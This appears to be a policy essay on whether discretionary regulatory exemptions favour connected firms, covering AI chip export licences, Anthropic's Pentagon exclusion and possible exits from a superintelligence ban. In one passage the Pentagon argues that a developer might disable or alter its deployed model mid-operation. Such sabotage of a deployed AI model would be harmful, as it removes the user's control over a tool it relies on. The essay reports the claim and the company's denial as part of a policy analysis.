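A buyer usually has to pick one winner for each contract, while a regulator can often approve every applicant. Bidders also name a price, which lets an auction replace much of the official's judgement. Exemption requests have no comparable number, so someone still has to judge whether a mine would be as safe under a different rule, or whether a refinery is suffering hardship.

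The benefits of discretion may be smaller for exemptions than for procurement. A town that hires a bad builder gets a bad school, which gives honest officials a reason to choose well. If a regulator exempts a careless factory, the harm falls mostly on the factory's workers and neighbours. Exemptions also have no obvious equivalent to inviting more bidders. Letting competitors comment comes closest, but in the steel programme it gave American producers an easy way to block their customers' imports. The exemptions most like procurement are regulatory sandboxes with limited places.

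The procurement results show that discretion can lead to favouritism, but not how much to expect in an exemption programme. That depends partly on the programme's safeguards. ACUS, the federal advisory body on procedure, asks agencies to set standards for waivers in advance, announce how long each waiver lasts and consider inviting public comments before approving one. Its recommendation does not include contact logs, appeals, independent review or limits on political appointees.

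ACUS commissioned a supporting report from a law professor, Aaron Nielson, who surveyed nine agencies and interviewed officials at four. Nielson (2018), in *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*, found that their practices had little in common:

| Agency | Requests a year | Share granted | Publishes decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | About 50 | About 36% | Yes |
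| Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau | Fewer than 25 | About 85% | No |
| Federal Aviation Administration, excluding drones | 400–500 | About 75% | Yes |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | About 1,100 | Just under 60% | Generally |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | About 16,000 | 70–85% | Generally |

The survey describes procedures and does not test for favouritism. The approval rates can't establish whether there was favouritism either. For example, many of the mine agency's petitioners withdrew their requests without being refused.

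### Fixed criteria

Clear criteria are meant to stop officials from stressing one factor for a friend and another for everyone else. A lottery goes further and leaves officials no choice. In Ecuador, politically connected firms gained most from contracts that officials awarded with high discretion, and had no sizeable advantage in contracts awarded by lottery, according to *Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts*. A lottery would be a poor way to grant safety exemptions, but the comparison is good evidence that connections help firms by influencing officials' choices.

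Officials can get around fixed criteria by manipulating the facts used to apply them, as the Hungarian agencies did with their estimates. They can also write criteria that suit a particular firm. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) studied two Czech reforms and found that limiting discretion lowered prices, but not in contracts that connected firms won. Stricter rules may therefore have the least effect where favouritism is the problem.

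Rigid criteria also produce bad decisions in unusual cases. The Employee Benefits Security Administration, which oversees workplace pensions, told Nielson that a decision may depend on one small detail. Stricter criteria might force it to approve applications it would now refuse, or to refuse deserving ones.

Large firms may find fixed criteria easier to meet, and they can help write them. If a regulator required three years of safety data from every applicant, officials could apply the rule impartially and still exclude every start-up. An established company would also have the staff to argue for such a rule when the regulator asked for comments, just as steelmakers pressed for changes to the exclusion process.

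Vague criteria don't necessarily help small firms. Nielson thinks big, established companies almost certainly find waivers easier to navigate than small competitors do. At the alcohol and tobacco bureau, larger manufacturers applied for exceptions more often, although smaller ones may have needed fewer.

A sensible compromise is to specify the result an applicant must achieve and let the applicant choose the method. A mine can win an exemption from a safety standard by showing that another method would protect miners at least as well. The mine agency normally forbids blowing dust off miners with compressed air, but it began readily approving requests to do so once an outside company had built a safe machine for the purpose. ACUS recommends this approach where the law allows it. Officials still have to judge the evidence, and a small firm may struggle to pay for tests, but the firm does not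 have to copy its larger rivals' methods.

### Published reasons

Officials who have to explain a decision in public will find it harder to treat similar firms differently. Courts sometimes require such an explanation. In a case Nielson describes, a company missed the deadline for a complaint to the Federal Communications Commission, partly because its filing fee was $5 short. The commission excused the mistake, but in 2008 a federal appeals court rejected the waiver because the commission had not identified any special circumstances. The court warned that officials could otherwise excuse the parties they liked.

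No study in this literature appears to have measured how much publishing the reasons for decisions reduces favouritism. The clearest benefit of publishing them is that outsiders can check the decisions, as researchers did with the tariffs on Chinese goods. Outsiders can't check the alcohol and tobacco bureau's decisions, which it keeps private mainly because of tax confidentiality.

Officials can evade a requirement to explain their decisions by using standard phrases that would fit any application, or by calling the important facts confidential. ACUS allows agencies to withhold explanations for reasons such as privacy, and suggests that they explain representative cases. That would help applicants understand the standard, but if officials chose the cases, they could leave out any that involved favouritism. Publishing the facts behind every decision, with confidential details removed, would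 be a better check.

Publicity can also deter firms from applying. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau created a programme that let companies test new customer disclosures under relaxed rules, but none had applied by the time of Nielson's study. Officials did not know why, but suspected that companies might not want the scrutiny. Companies might also have been unwilling to pay the cost of going first.

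### Contact logs

A contact log records who met or called officials about an application and what they discussed. It is meant to stop private lobbying from influencing a decision without the other side's knowledge. The steel programme needed one, because auditors found no official record of what was said in such meetings.

There is no evidence that contact logs reduce favouritism, and they are easy to evade. A company can talk to a member of Congress or the White House, who then calls the agency. A log that covers only direct contact with applicants would miss this, and would also miss an official's conversation with a former colleague who now works for the firm. The log would need to cover anyone who raises an application, including politicians. Even then, it would depend on officials recording contacts they would rather hide, so it would work best with penalties for omissions. Its main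 value may be to give auditors and courts a record to check.

### Independent review

Reviewers outside the agency can catch decisions that its own managers would overlook. Some of the best evidence comes from *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), which found that favouritism towards politically connected firms in the Czech Republic raised contract prices by 6% of the estimated cost without improving quality. The effect was smaller for projects partly funded by the European Union, which received extra oversight from a higher level of government. Those projects may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that review can help when the reviewer doesn't answer to the same local politicians.

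Review can also be counterproductive. Szucs cites research by Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz that found rigorous audits made buyers more inclined to use high-discretion procedures. If auditors mostly check whether officials followed the steps of an auction, officials can avoid trouble by not holding one. An honest expert may also do better without a supervisor who knows less about the work. Decarolis and colleagues cite an experiment in which prices fell when decision-making power shifted from monitors to procurement officers.

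An agency can ignore its reviewer, as EPA did when it denied relief that the Energy Department had recommended for refineries. A reviewer should at least be able to make the agency explain why it disagrees. Timing also matters, because an audit published after thousands of decisions may improve the next round but does little for firms that have already lost out.

### Appeals

An appeal lets an applicant challenge a biased or careless refusal. The mine agency has one of the more complete systems that Nielson examined. It publishes each petition, takes comments (often from unions), and sends investigators to the mine. The losing side can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the agency's assistant secretary. The steps that make the hearing fair also delay the decision, and the whole process takes about nine months on average.

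Few people challenge exemption decisions in court. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which handles hundreds of requests a year, could remember only one lawsuit over an exemption, and it never reached a formal ruling. This might mean that applicants are satisfied, that suing costs too much, or that firms fear the retaliation Epstein described.

Appeals can help an unconnected firm win an exemption, but they do little to take one away from a favoured firm. A refused applicant has a reason to challenge the decision, while a firm that receives an undeserved exemption will keep quiet. Its competitors or neighbours may not know about the exemption, and a court may rule that they have no standing to sue. Giving affected outsiders a right to appeal would help, though large competitors might use it to delay their rivals.

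### Class exemptions

Class exemptions remove officials' choice between firms, and they can also be easy to use. Coal mines, for example, once had to supply miners with a new type of emergency breathing device, but manufacturers could not deliver the devices in time. The mine agency told all mines that it would not cite them if they could prove they had placed an order, which a small mine could do with just a receipt. This was strictly a decision not to enforce the rule, but it worked like a class exemption.

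Nielson agrees with the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) that an agency should consider changing a rule after approving many similar requests for exemptions. Changing the rule would save small firms the cost of applying. But if officials had approved the earlier requests as favours, it would extend a bad policy to a whole industry.

Lawmakers can define an exempt class so narrowly that only one firm fits, and firms can change their behaviour to fit a broader one. The clustering of Hungarian contracts below 25 million forints shows how quickly people respond to a limit. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, finds that Italian administrations also set contract values just below the limits that would have reduced their discretion. A class exemption is harder to abuse if it depends on something that neither the applicant nor the official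 can easily adjust.

### Limits on political appointees

Leaving decisions to career staff is meant to keep politicians from rewarding their supporters. Nielson sees a case for this, but also for involving political appointees, because voters can hold an appointee's superiors responsible for what the appointee does. The agencies that answered Nielson's question said that outsiders generally took no part in their decisions. However, these were self-reports, and the White House has since granted air-pollution exemptions directly.

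The evidence from procurement doesn't clearly favour keeping politicians out. *Procurement with Manipulation* found manipulation in administrations led by appointed officials, but not in those led by elected ones. The appointed officials were not necessarily political appointees in the American sense, but the result suggests that removing elected politicians does not by itself make officials follow the rules.

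A minister who can't decide individual cases may still influence the careers of those who do, as politicians could at Pakistan's government banks. A ban on political appointees deciding cases would therefore need to come with protection for staff against dismissal or transfer over their decisions. Appointees could still set general policy in public, since a policy change that helped one firm would usually have to help others too.

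## How have AI companies fared when governments decide case by case?

Governments have made few case-by-case decisions about AI companies, so nobody can yet compare approval rates for connected and unconnected developers. The record consists mainly of two American disputes. In one, the Trump administration blocked sales of AI chips to China, then allowed them after repeated conversations with the chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips. In the other, the Defense Department excluded Anthropic's Claude models after a quarrel over military uses of AI. Nvidia's access to the president probably influenced policy, but the policy change also benefited its main rival. Anthropic's experience suggests that discretion can also hurt a company that has fallen out with the government.

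### How officials decide on a chip licence

A company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also decided the steel and aluminium exclusions. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications too. If the departments disagree, a committee with a Commerce Department chair decides, and a losing department can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president.

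The Bureau of Industry and Security used to apply a presumption of denial to export licenses for advanced chips, meaning it would normally refuse them. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. An applicant must certify that exports won't delay American orders and that the buyer will screen its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

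These conditions determine which applications get a case-by-case review. They include no criteria for choosing among applications that meet all of them, so the bureau and the other departments still have a lot of discretion.

Some of the conditions favour established companies. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so a start-up that launched one in March 2026 could not use this route, even if the chip was not very powerful. A company's shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half its American shipments of that product. A firm that had shipped a million chips in the United States could send up to 500,000 to China, while one that had shipped 10,000 could send only 5,000.

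### What the companies paid and received

In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and for similar AMD chips. This effectively stopped the sales. China had provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and 24% of AMD's. The administration reversed its position in July, and in August both companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

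President Trump went further in December 2025, allowing sales of the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in exchange for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The government collects the surcharge as an import tariff, which avoids the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but the tariff can apply because they must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The tariff took effect alongside the new licensing rule and uses the same performance limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

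A payment to the Treasury differs from a favour to a politician because the public gets the money. But it also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security experts might oppose.

The Commerce Department normally keeps licence applications confidential, but the leaders of certain congressional committees can demand them. The Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks explained this when Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, requested records on chip sales to China. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published some licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that the department had approved more than 879,000.

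That is about 26% of the chips requested, but it isn't comparable to the approval rates for tariff exclusions. Officials may have approved many applications for smaller quantities, or left others undecided. Companies may also have requested more chips than they expected to sell, as some steel importers did.

*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, covers approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. These included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. Commerce replied that the January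 rule had added significant security requirements, and Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than were approved. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, then stopped shipping them (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). If each chip cost $30,000, those sales came to about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved by May.

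### Did access to the president matter?

The timing of the decisions looks suspicious. The Sun Malaysia, citing the Financial Times, reported that Trump changed course on the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him at the White House. Three weeks later, Nvidia still had no licences. Huang met Trump again, and the bureau began issuing them within two days.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that Trump and Huang had discussed the sales "more than a dozen times" before the H200 decision (Asianet Newsable). Huang also met Republican senators that December, though John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped the meeting and told reporters that Huang was not an objective source on whether to sell chips to China (Fortune, 2025). Few chip start-ups could get that much access to the president, however strong their case.

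Nvidia also has financial ties to Trump. The New York Times reported that the company had pledged $25 million to his White House ballroom project (Barber, 2026, *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings*), and Trump owns Nvidia shares (Porter, 2026, *Trump hands the tech bros control over policy*).

The official explanation, which Kessler gave in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, is that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Huang had made much the same argument to Trump, that Chinese developers should keep using American chips instead of switching to Chinese ones. A person familiar with the discussions also told Bloomberg that Trump saw less security risk because the Chinese company Huawei already offered comparable systems (*Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025). Huang may therefore have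 persuaded officials with an argument, which fits the information theory of lobbying better than a quid pro quo. Officials could still have made a bad decision in good faith if they heard mostly from Nvidia.

Other facts fit poorly with the idea that Nvidia bought its licences. In April 2025, WBHM carried a report, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20, but the administration still imposed the restriction that month. Nvidia would presumably also like to sell chips more powerful than the H200, but the 2026 rule keeps the presumption of denial for them.

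The administration blocked and released AMD's chips at the same times as Nvidia's, took the same 15% share, and named an AMD chip in the January rule. Huang's meetings therefore seem to have changed the policy for a class of chips instead of winning an exemption for one company. But Nvidia still benefits far more than any other company from a rule open to everyone, because its market share is so large.

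Barber suggests comparing how officials treated Nvidia with how they treated other companies seeking permission. A researcher could start by searching the committee's records for Chinese buyers that both Nvidia and AMD had applied to supply. With only two large exporters, though, the comparison could reveal only an obvious bias.

### Speed and enforcement

Officials can also favour a company by deciding its applications quickly or by failing to act against suspected breaches. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some approvals went ahead over other agencies' objections. If so, the review by several departments was a weaker check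 than it looked. The reports don't establish why Kessler was in a hurry. As an under secretary, he may have been pushing staff to carry out a policy the president had already announced, without caring which company gained.

The dispute over enforcement concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Citing six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026, but Lutnick repeatedly delayed it. They write that Lutnick warned that new controls would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied their claim that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and did not immediately comment on the rest. Bessent later said publicly that no further restrictions were needed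 (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, Nvidia benefited from the delay even though the president had decided against its customer. A safeguard that only logged contacts with the White House would have missed this.

Trump's relationship with the company grew even closer that month. Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which Huang and the Chinese government dispute. According to *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pushed Nvidia's board to bring him back. Officials judging Nvidia's applications very likely knew how the president felt about its chief executive.

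Congress, by contrast, has pushed for tighter controls. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten licensing of AI chips, despite opposition within the White House (Roll Call, 2026). On 3 December senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling. At his Senate Banking Committee hearing, Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026). A company's political connections can therefore attract scrutiny as well as favours, though here most of the scrutiny came after officials had approved the licences.

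### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic was on poor terms with the administration well before its dispute with the Defense Department. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to get regulations that would benefit it.

Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three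 days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

The department held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation it disapproved of. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so once the military had deployed the model, that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government was punishing it for speaking out.

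Courts have disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction in a related case, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company was considering its options.

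The ruling is good evidence that the department had a lawful reason to exclude Claude, but it doesn't settle whether Hegseth would have been as severe with a company the administration liked. Ending the contract would have stopped Anthropic from imposing its terms, but the risk label also affected its sales to other companies. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that defence contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

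OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted the "all lawful uses" wording that Anthropic had rejected, but said the contract also limited domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If those limits were equivalent to Anthropic's, the department treated similar companies differently, though the difference in wording means the two offers were not the same. Politics may have made the department less willing to compromise with Anthropic, but one pair of companies can't show how much.

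### Lobbying, elections and hiring

Companies that might one day apply for AI exemptions already spend heavily on politics. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Google and Microsoft each spent more than Nvidia but less than Meta. Nvidia had spent less than $1 million in 2024. Its lobbying grew as it had more at stake in export policy, as costly signalling would predict. Full-year lobbying figures for 2026 aren't due until January 2027.

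These lobbying totals are a poor guide to favour with the administration. OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar amounts, but only one of them lost its place in the department's systems. Lobbying reports also don't measure the value of a chief executive's calls to the president. Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he was regularly in contact with administration officials, according to *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls*.

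AI companies, executives and investors also funded opposing sides in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Meta set aside $65 million for its own committees in state elections. These figures cover only part of the campaign, so the final totals were presumably higher.

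Brockman and his wife Anna also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. That donation came before OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department, and Anthropic's gift to Public First Action came less than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. Despite this timing, there is no public evidence that either donation affected the department's decisions, and the department had begun demanding the new contract language in January. Fotak and colleagues could look for a pattern across thousands of tariff requests, which isn't possible with only two companies and one dispute.

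People also move between AI companies and government. Sacks was a technology investor before joining the White House. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who came from the data company Scale AI, runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would handle applications under Senator Cruz's proposed sandbox. In the other direction, Meta appointed Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser, as its president in January 2026. The following month, shortly before the department excluded it, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Hiring well-connected people improves a company's chance of a hearing but evidently doesn't guarantee a good result.

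### Other countries

China also decides case by case which companies may import Nvidia's chips. By August 2026 it had allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of the chips each company could buy under its US licences had to stay outside mainland China. Large companies may have been approved first because they had better connections with the authorities or because they had ordered the most chips. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a list of refused applicants.

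Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, and former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI. The British government has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties could help the companies if ministers had to decide on exemptions, but they are not evidence that the government has favoured them.

In the clearest European example, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the French AI company Mistral and campaigned for lighter duties on general-purpose models while the European Union was negotiating the rules in its AI Act. France also argued for lighter duties. Any change would have applied to Mistral's competitors too, much as AMD gained from the decisions that Nvidia had sought.

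## Would case-by-case exits from a general-AI ban favour the connected?

No government has banned general AI, so nobody knows which developers a regulator would exempt. The best evidence comes from the proposals for a ban and the record of other exemption programmes. It suggests that connections would probably help some developers, but that outsiders would struggle to prove this because so few developers would apply.

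### Who would decide on exceptions?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Meeting these conditions would end the ban for everyone rather than exempt one developer, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they have been met. A government could measure public support with a referendum. Scientific consensus is harder to measure because someone has to decide whose opinion counts, and AI companies employ many of the relevant scientists.

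A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would create a cabinet-level agency to review advanced AI models. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until the agency had rules and a review process. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The summary lists no exemptions from the ban. But the ban covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so an official who ruled that a model fell just short would in effect exempt its developer. The president would choose the head of the agency.

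The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

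The draft treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions, even above the 10²⁴ limit, for medical technology, driverless cars, tests of a model's safety and anything else "deemed safe by the Director-General". The first three resemble class exemptions, while the last is a case-by-case exit with no stated test. The United States and China would appoint the Director-General for four years and could recall them, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

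The two vetoes are a check on favouritism, since an American company with friends in Washington would also have to satisfy Beijing. But they give each government a reason to let the other's favourite through in exchange for its own. A developer from a third country would have no government with a veto to bargain for it, at least until the council admitted more members.

A 2023 proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, cited by Scher and colleagues, would instead allow only a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI and keep narrow AI legal for everyone. Officials would not have to choose between applicants, but the member governments would still have to decide who ran the consortium and who could use its models.

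### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a ban in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI. He proposes a law that would slow it down. Developers would have to assess risks, submit models for testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and admit outside evaluators to their offices. They would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the proposal would let the government block public releases and internal training if the risk were unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

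A developer needs permission under a ban, but under Amodei's plan it may go ahead unless the government stops it. Officials could then favour a company by doing nothing, which would be harder to detect than a favourable ruling on an application, unless the regulator had to record every review. They could also block a company they disliked, a risk that Anthropic's own dispute with the Defense Department makes easy to imagine.

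OpenAI's leaders made a related proposal on the same day. They want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If a regulator judged the proof, each threshold would work like a case-by-case exit.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs but the many businesses building small custom models can't. In October he had made a similar complaint about a bill he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

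Sacks is right about fixed costs. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it had sales of $10 billion, but half if it had sales of $10 million. Large companies would have this advantage even if officials were impartial. Lawmakers could reduce it by exempting small models as a class, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

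Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Officials would then have no permission to sell or give away, but courts would act mainly after the harm, which is little use against the disasters that supporters of a ban fear.

Amodei has an interest in the outcome too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A company in the lead has less to lose from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up.

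### The argument against case-by-case exits

The argument has four premises:

1. Officials with discretion over exemptions often favour connected or large applicants.
2. An AI regulator would have wide discretion and would depend on applicants for information.
3. An exit would be worth a great deal to the developer that won it.
4. A wrong grant could do irreversible harm.

If all four are true, developers would try hard to influence the regulator, some would get exemptions they didn't deserve, and nobody could undo the result.

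The evidence on exemptions is too weak to say that they "often" favour connected firms, so "sometimes" would be safer. Firms that lobbied did better in the exemption programme for Chinese goods but not in the one for steel, and nobody seems to have tested whether connections help refineries or sandbox applicants. The clearest evidence that discretion itself leads to favouritism comes from public procurement. Even occasional favouritism may be enough to argue against case-by-case exits when a single bad decision could be disastrous.

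Two features of an exit from a ban would also make favouritism more likely. The regulator would presumably refuse most applicants, whereas officials in the steel programme approved most requests, which left less room for connections to matter. A developer's rivals also could not use its exit, as importers could use one another's tariff exclusions.

### What could the regulator know?

Officials can't easily favour a weak application if everyone can see that it is weak, but the merit of an application to develop general AI would be very hard to judge. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they set limits on computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. A regulator that allowed a run above the limit would have to make that prediction. Honest experts would disagree, and an official who wanted to help a particular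 developer could probably find an expert who supported its application.

The regulator might have better access to information than USTR, which relied largely on what importers wrote on a form. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a monitored run would have to show the technical body all its code and training data, and hand over copies of the model on request. But the developer's own engineers would usually understand the system best. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this kind of research, so the regulator would have to recruit from the companies it oversaw or manage with less experienced staff. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there needs to be AI expertise "not owned by AI companies".

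This premise is therefore strong for general systems but weaker for narrow ones, because a regulator could test an X-ray-reading program on thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses.

### How large are the prize and the risk?

Karpf reports that Anthropic has been telling investors about a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch covering everything customers might conceivably spend, not a forecast. But if an exit brought a developer a thousandth of it, the exit would be worth $30 billion in revenue. By comparison, the average exclusion from the tariffs on Chinese goods saved importers less than $6 million a year. Raising the chance of winning $30 billion by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $30 million in expected revenue, more than Meta's entire federal lobbying budget for 2025, which was about $26 million.

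Companies have usually spent far less on influence than the Tullock contest predicts, so a huge prize might not attract heavy spending. The regulator could also make the prize smaller by allowing a developer to do research but not to sell the results, or by requiring it to share them. An exit on those terms would appeal mostly to developers that wanted to do the research.

A mistaken exit could do far more harm than a mistake in the other programmes, where, for example, a tariff exclusion lapsed after a year. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty holds that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the risk of human extinction nearer 10%, which they argue would still be unacceptable. Lesser mistakes can also be permanent, because governments can't stop people from using a model once its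 developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. The draft treaty accepts this for existing models and would prevent only large amounts of further training.

A few bad exemptions could account for much of the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator exempts ten projects and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If two of the ten exemptions instead go to careless projects that won them through connections, and each of those has a 5% chance, the overall chance rises to 16.7%.

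Some exits would be less dangerous. Inspectors could pause a monitored run that showed worrying behaviour, and a hospital could stop using a faulty diagnostic tool. A superintelligence would also endanger the officials themselves, unlike an exempted factory in a distant town. That should make them careful, but an official who thinks the risk is exaggerated would see little harm in granting a friend an exemption.

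### Does size indicate safety?

Large developers may deserve exemptions more often if they take better precautions, and approving them for that reason would not be favouritism. Protecting a model from foreign spies and testing it for dangerous abilities both take specialised staff. Stanton reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. A start-up that was running out of money might not have been able to wait.

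But the largest developers also have the most dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A regulator should therefore check a developer's precautions directly instead of treating a large safety team as proof of them. The regulator could also make some precautions cheaper for small developers. The draft treaty would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities, and a small developer could rent space in one instead of building its own.

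### What if the government is the applicant?

A ban might also constrain the government's own security agencies. According to VandeHei and Allen, unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. An intelligence agency might ask to keep developing models with such abilities during a ban.

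That agency might also advise the regulator on other applicants, as the Defense Department does on chip exports. It would want its application kept secret, and the company that built the agency's model would benefit without applying in its own name. A study of lobbying and campaign contributions would miss this kind of connection.

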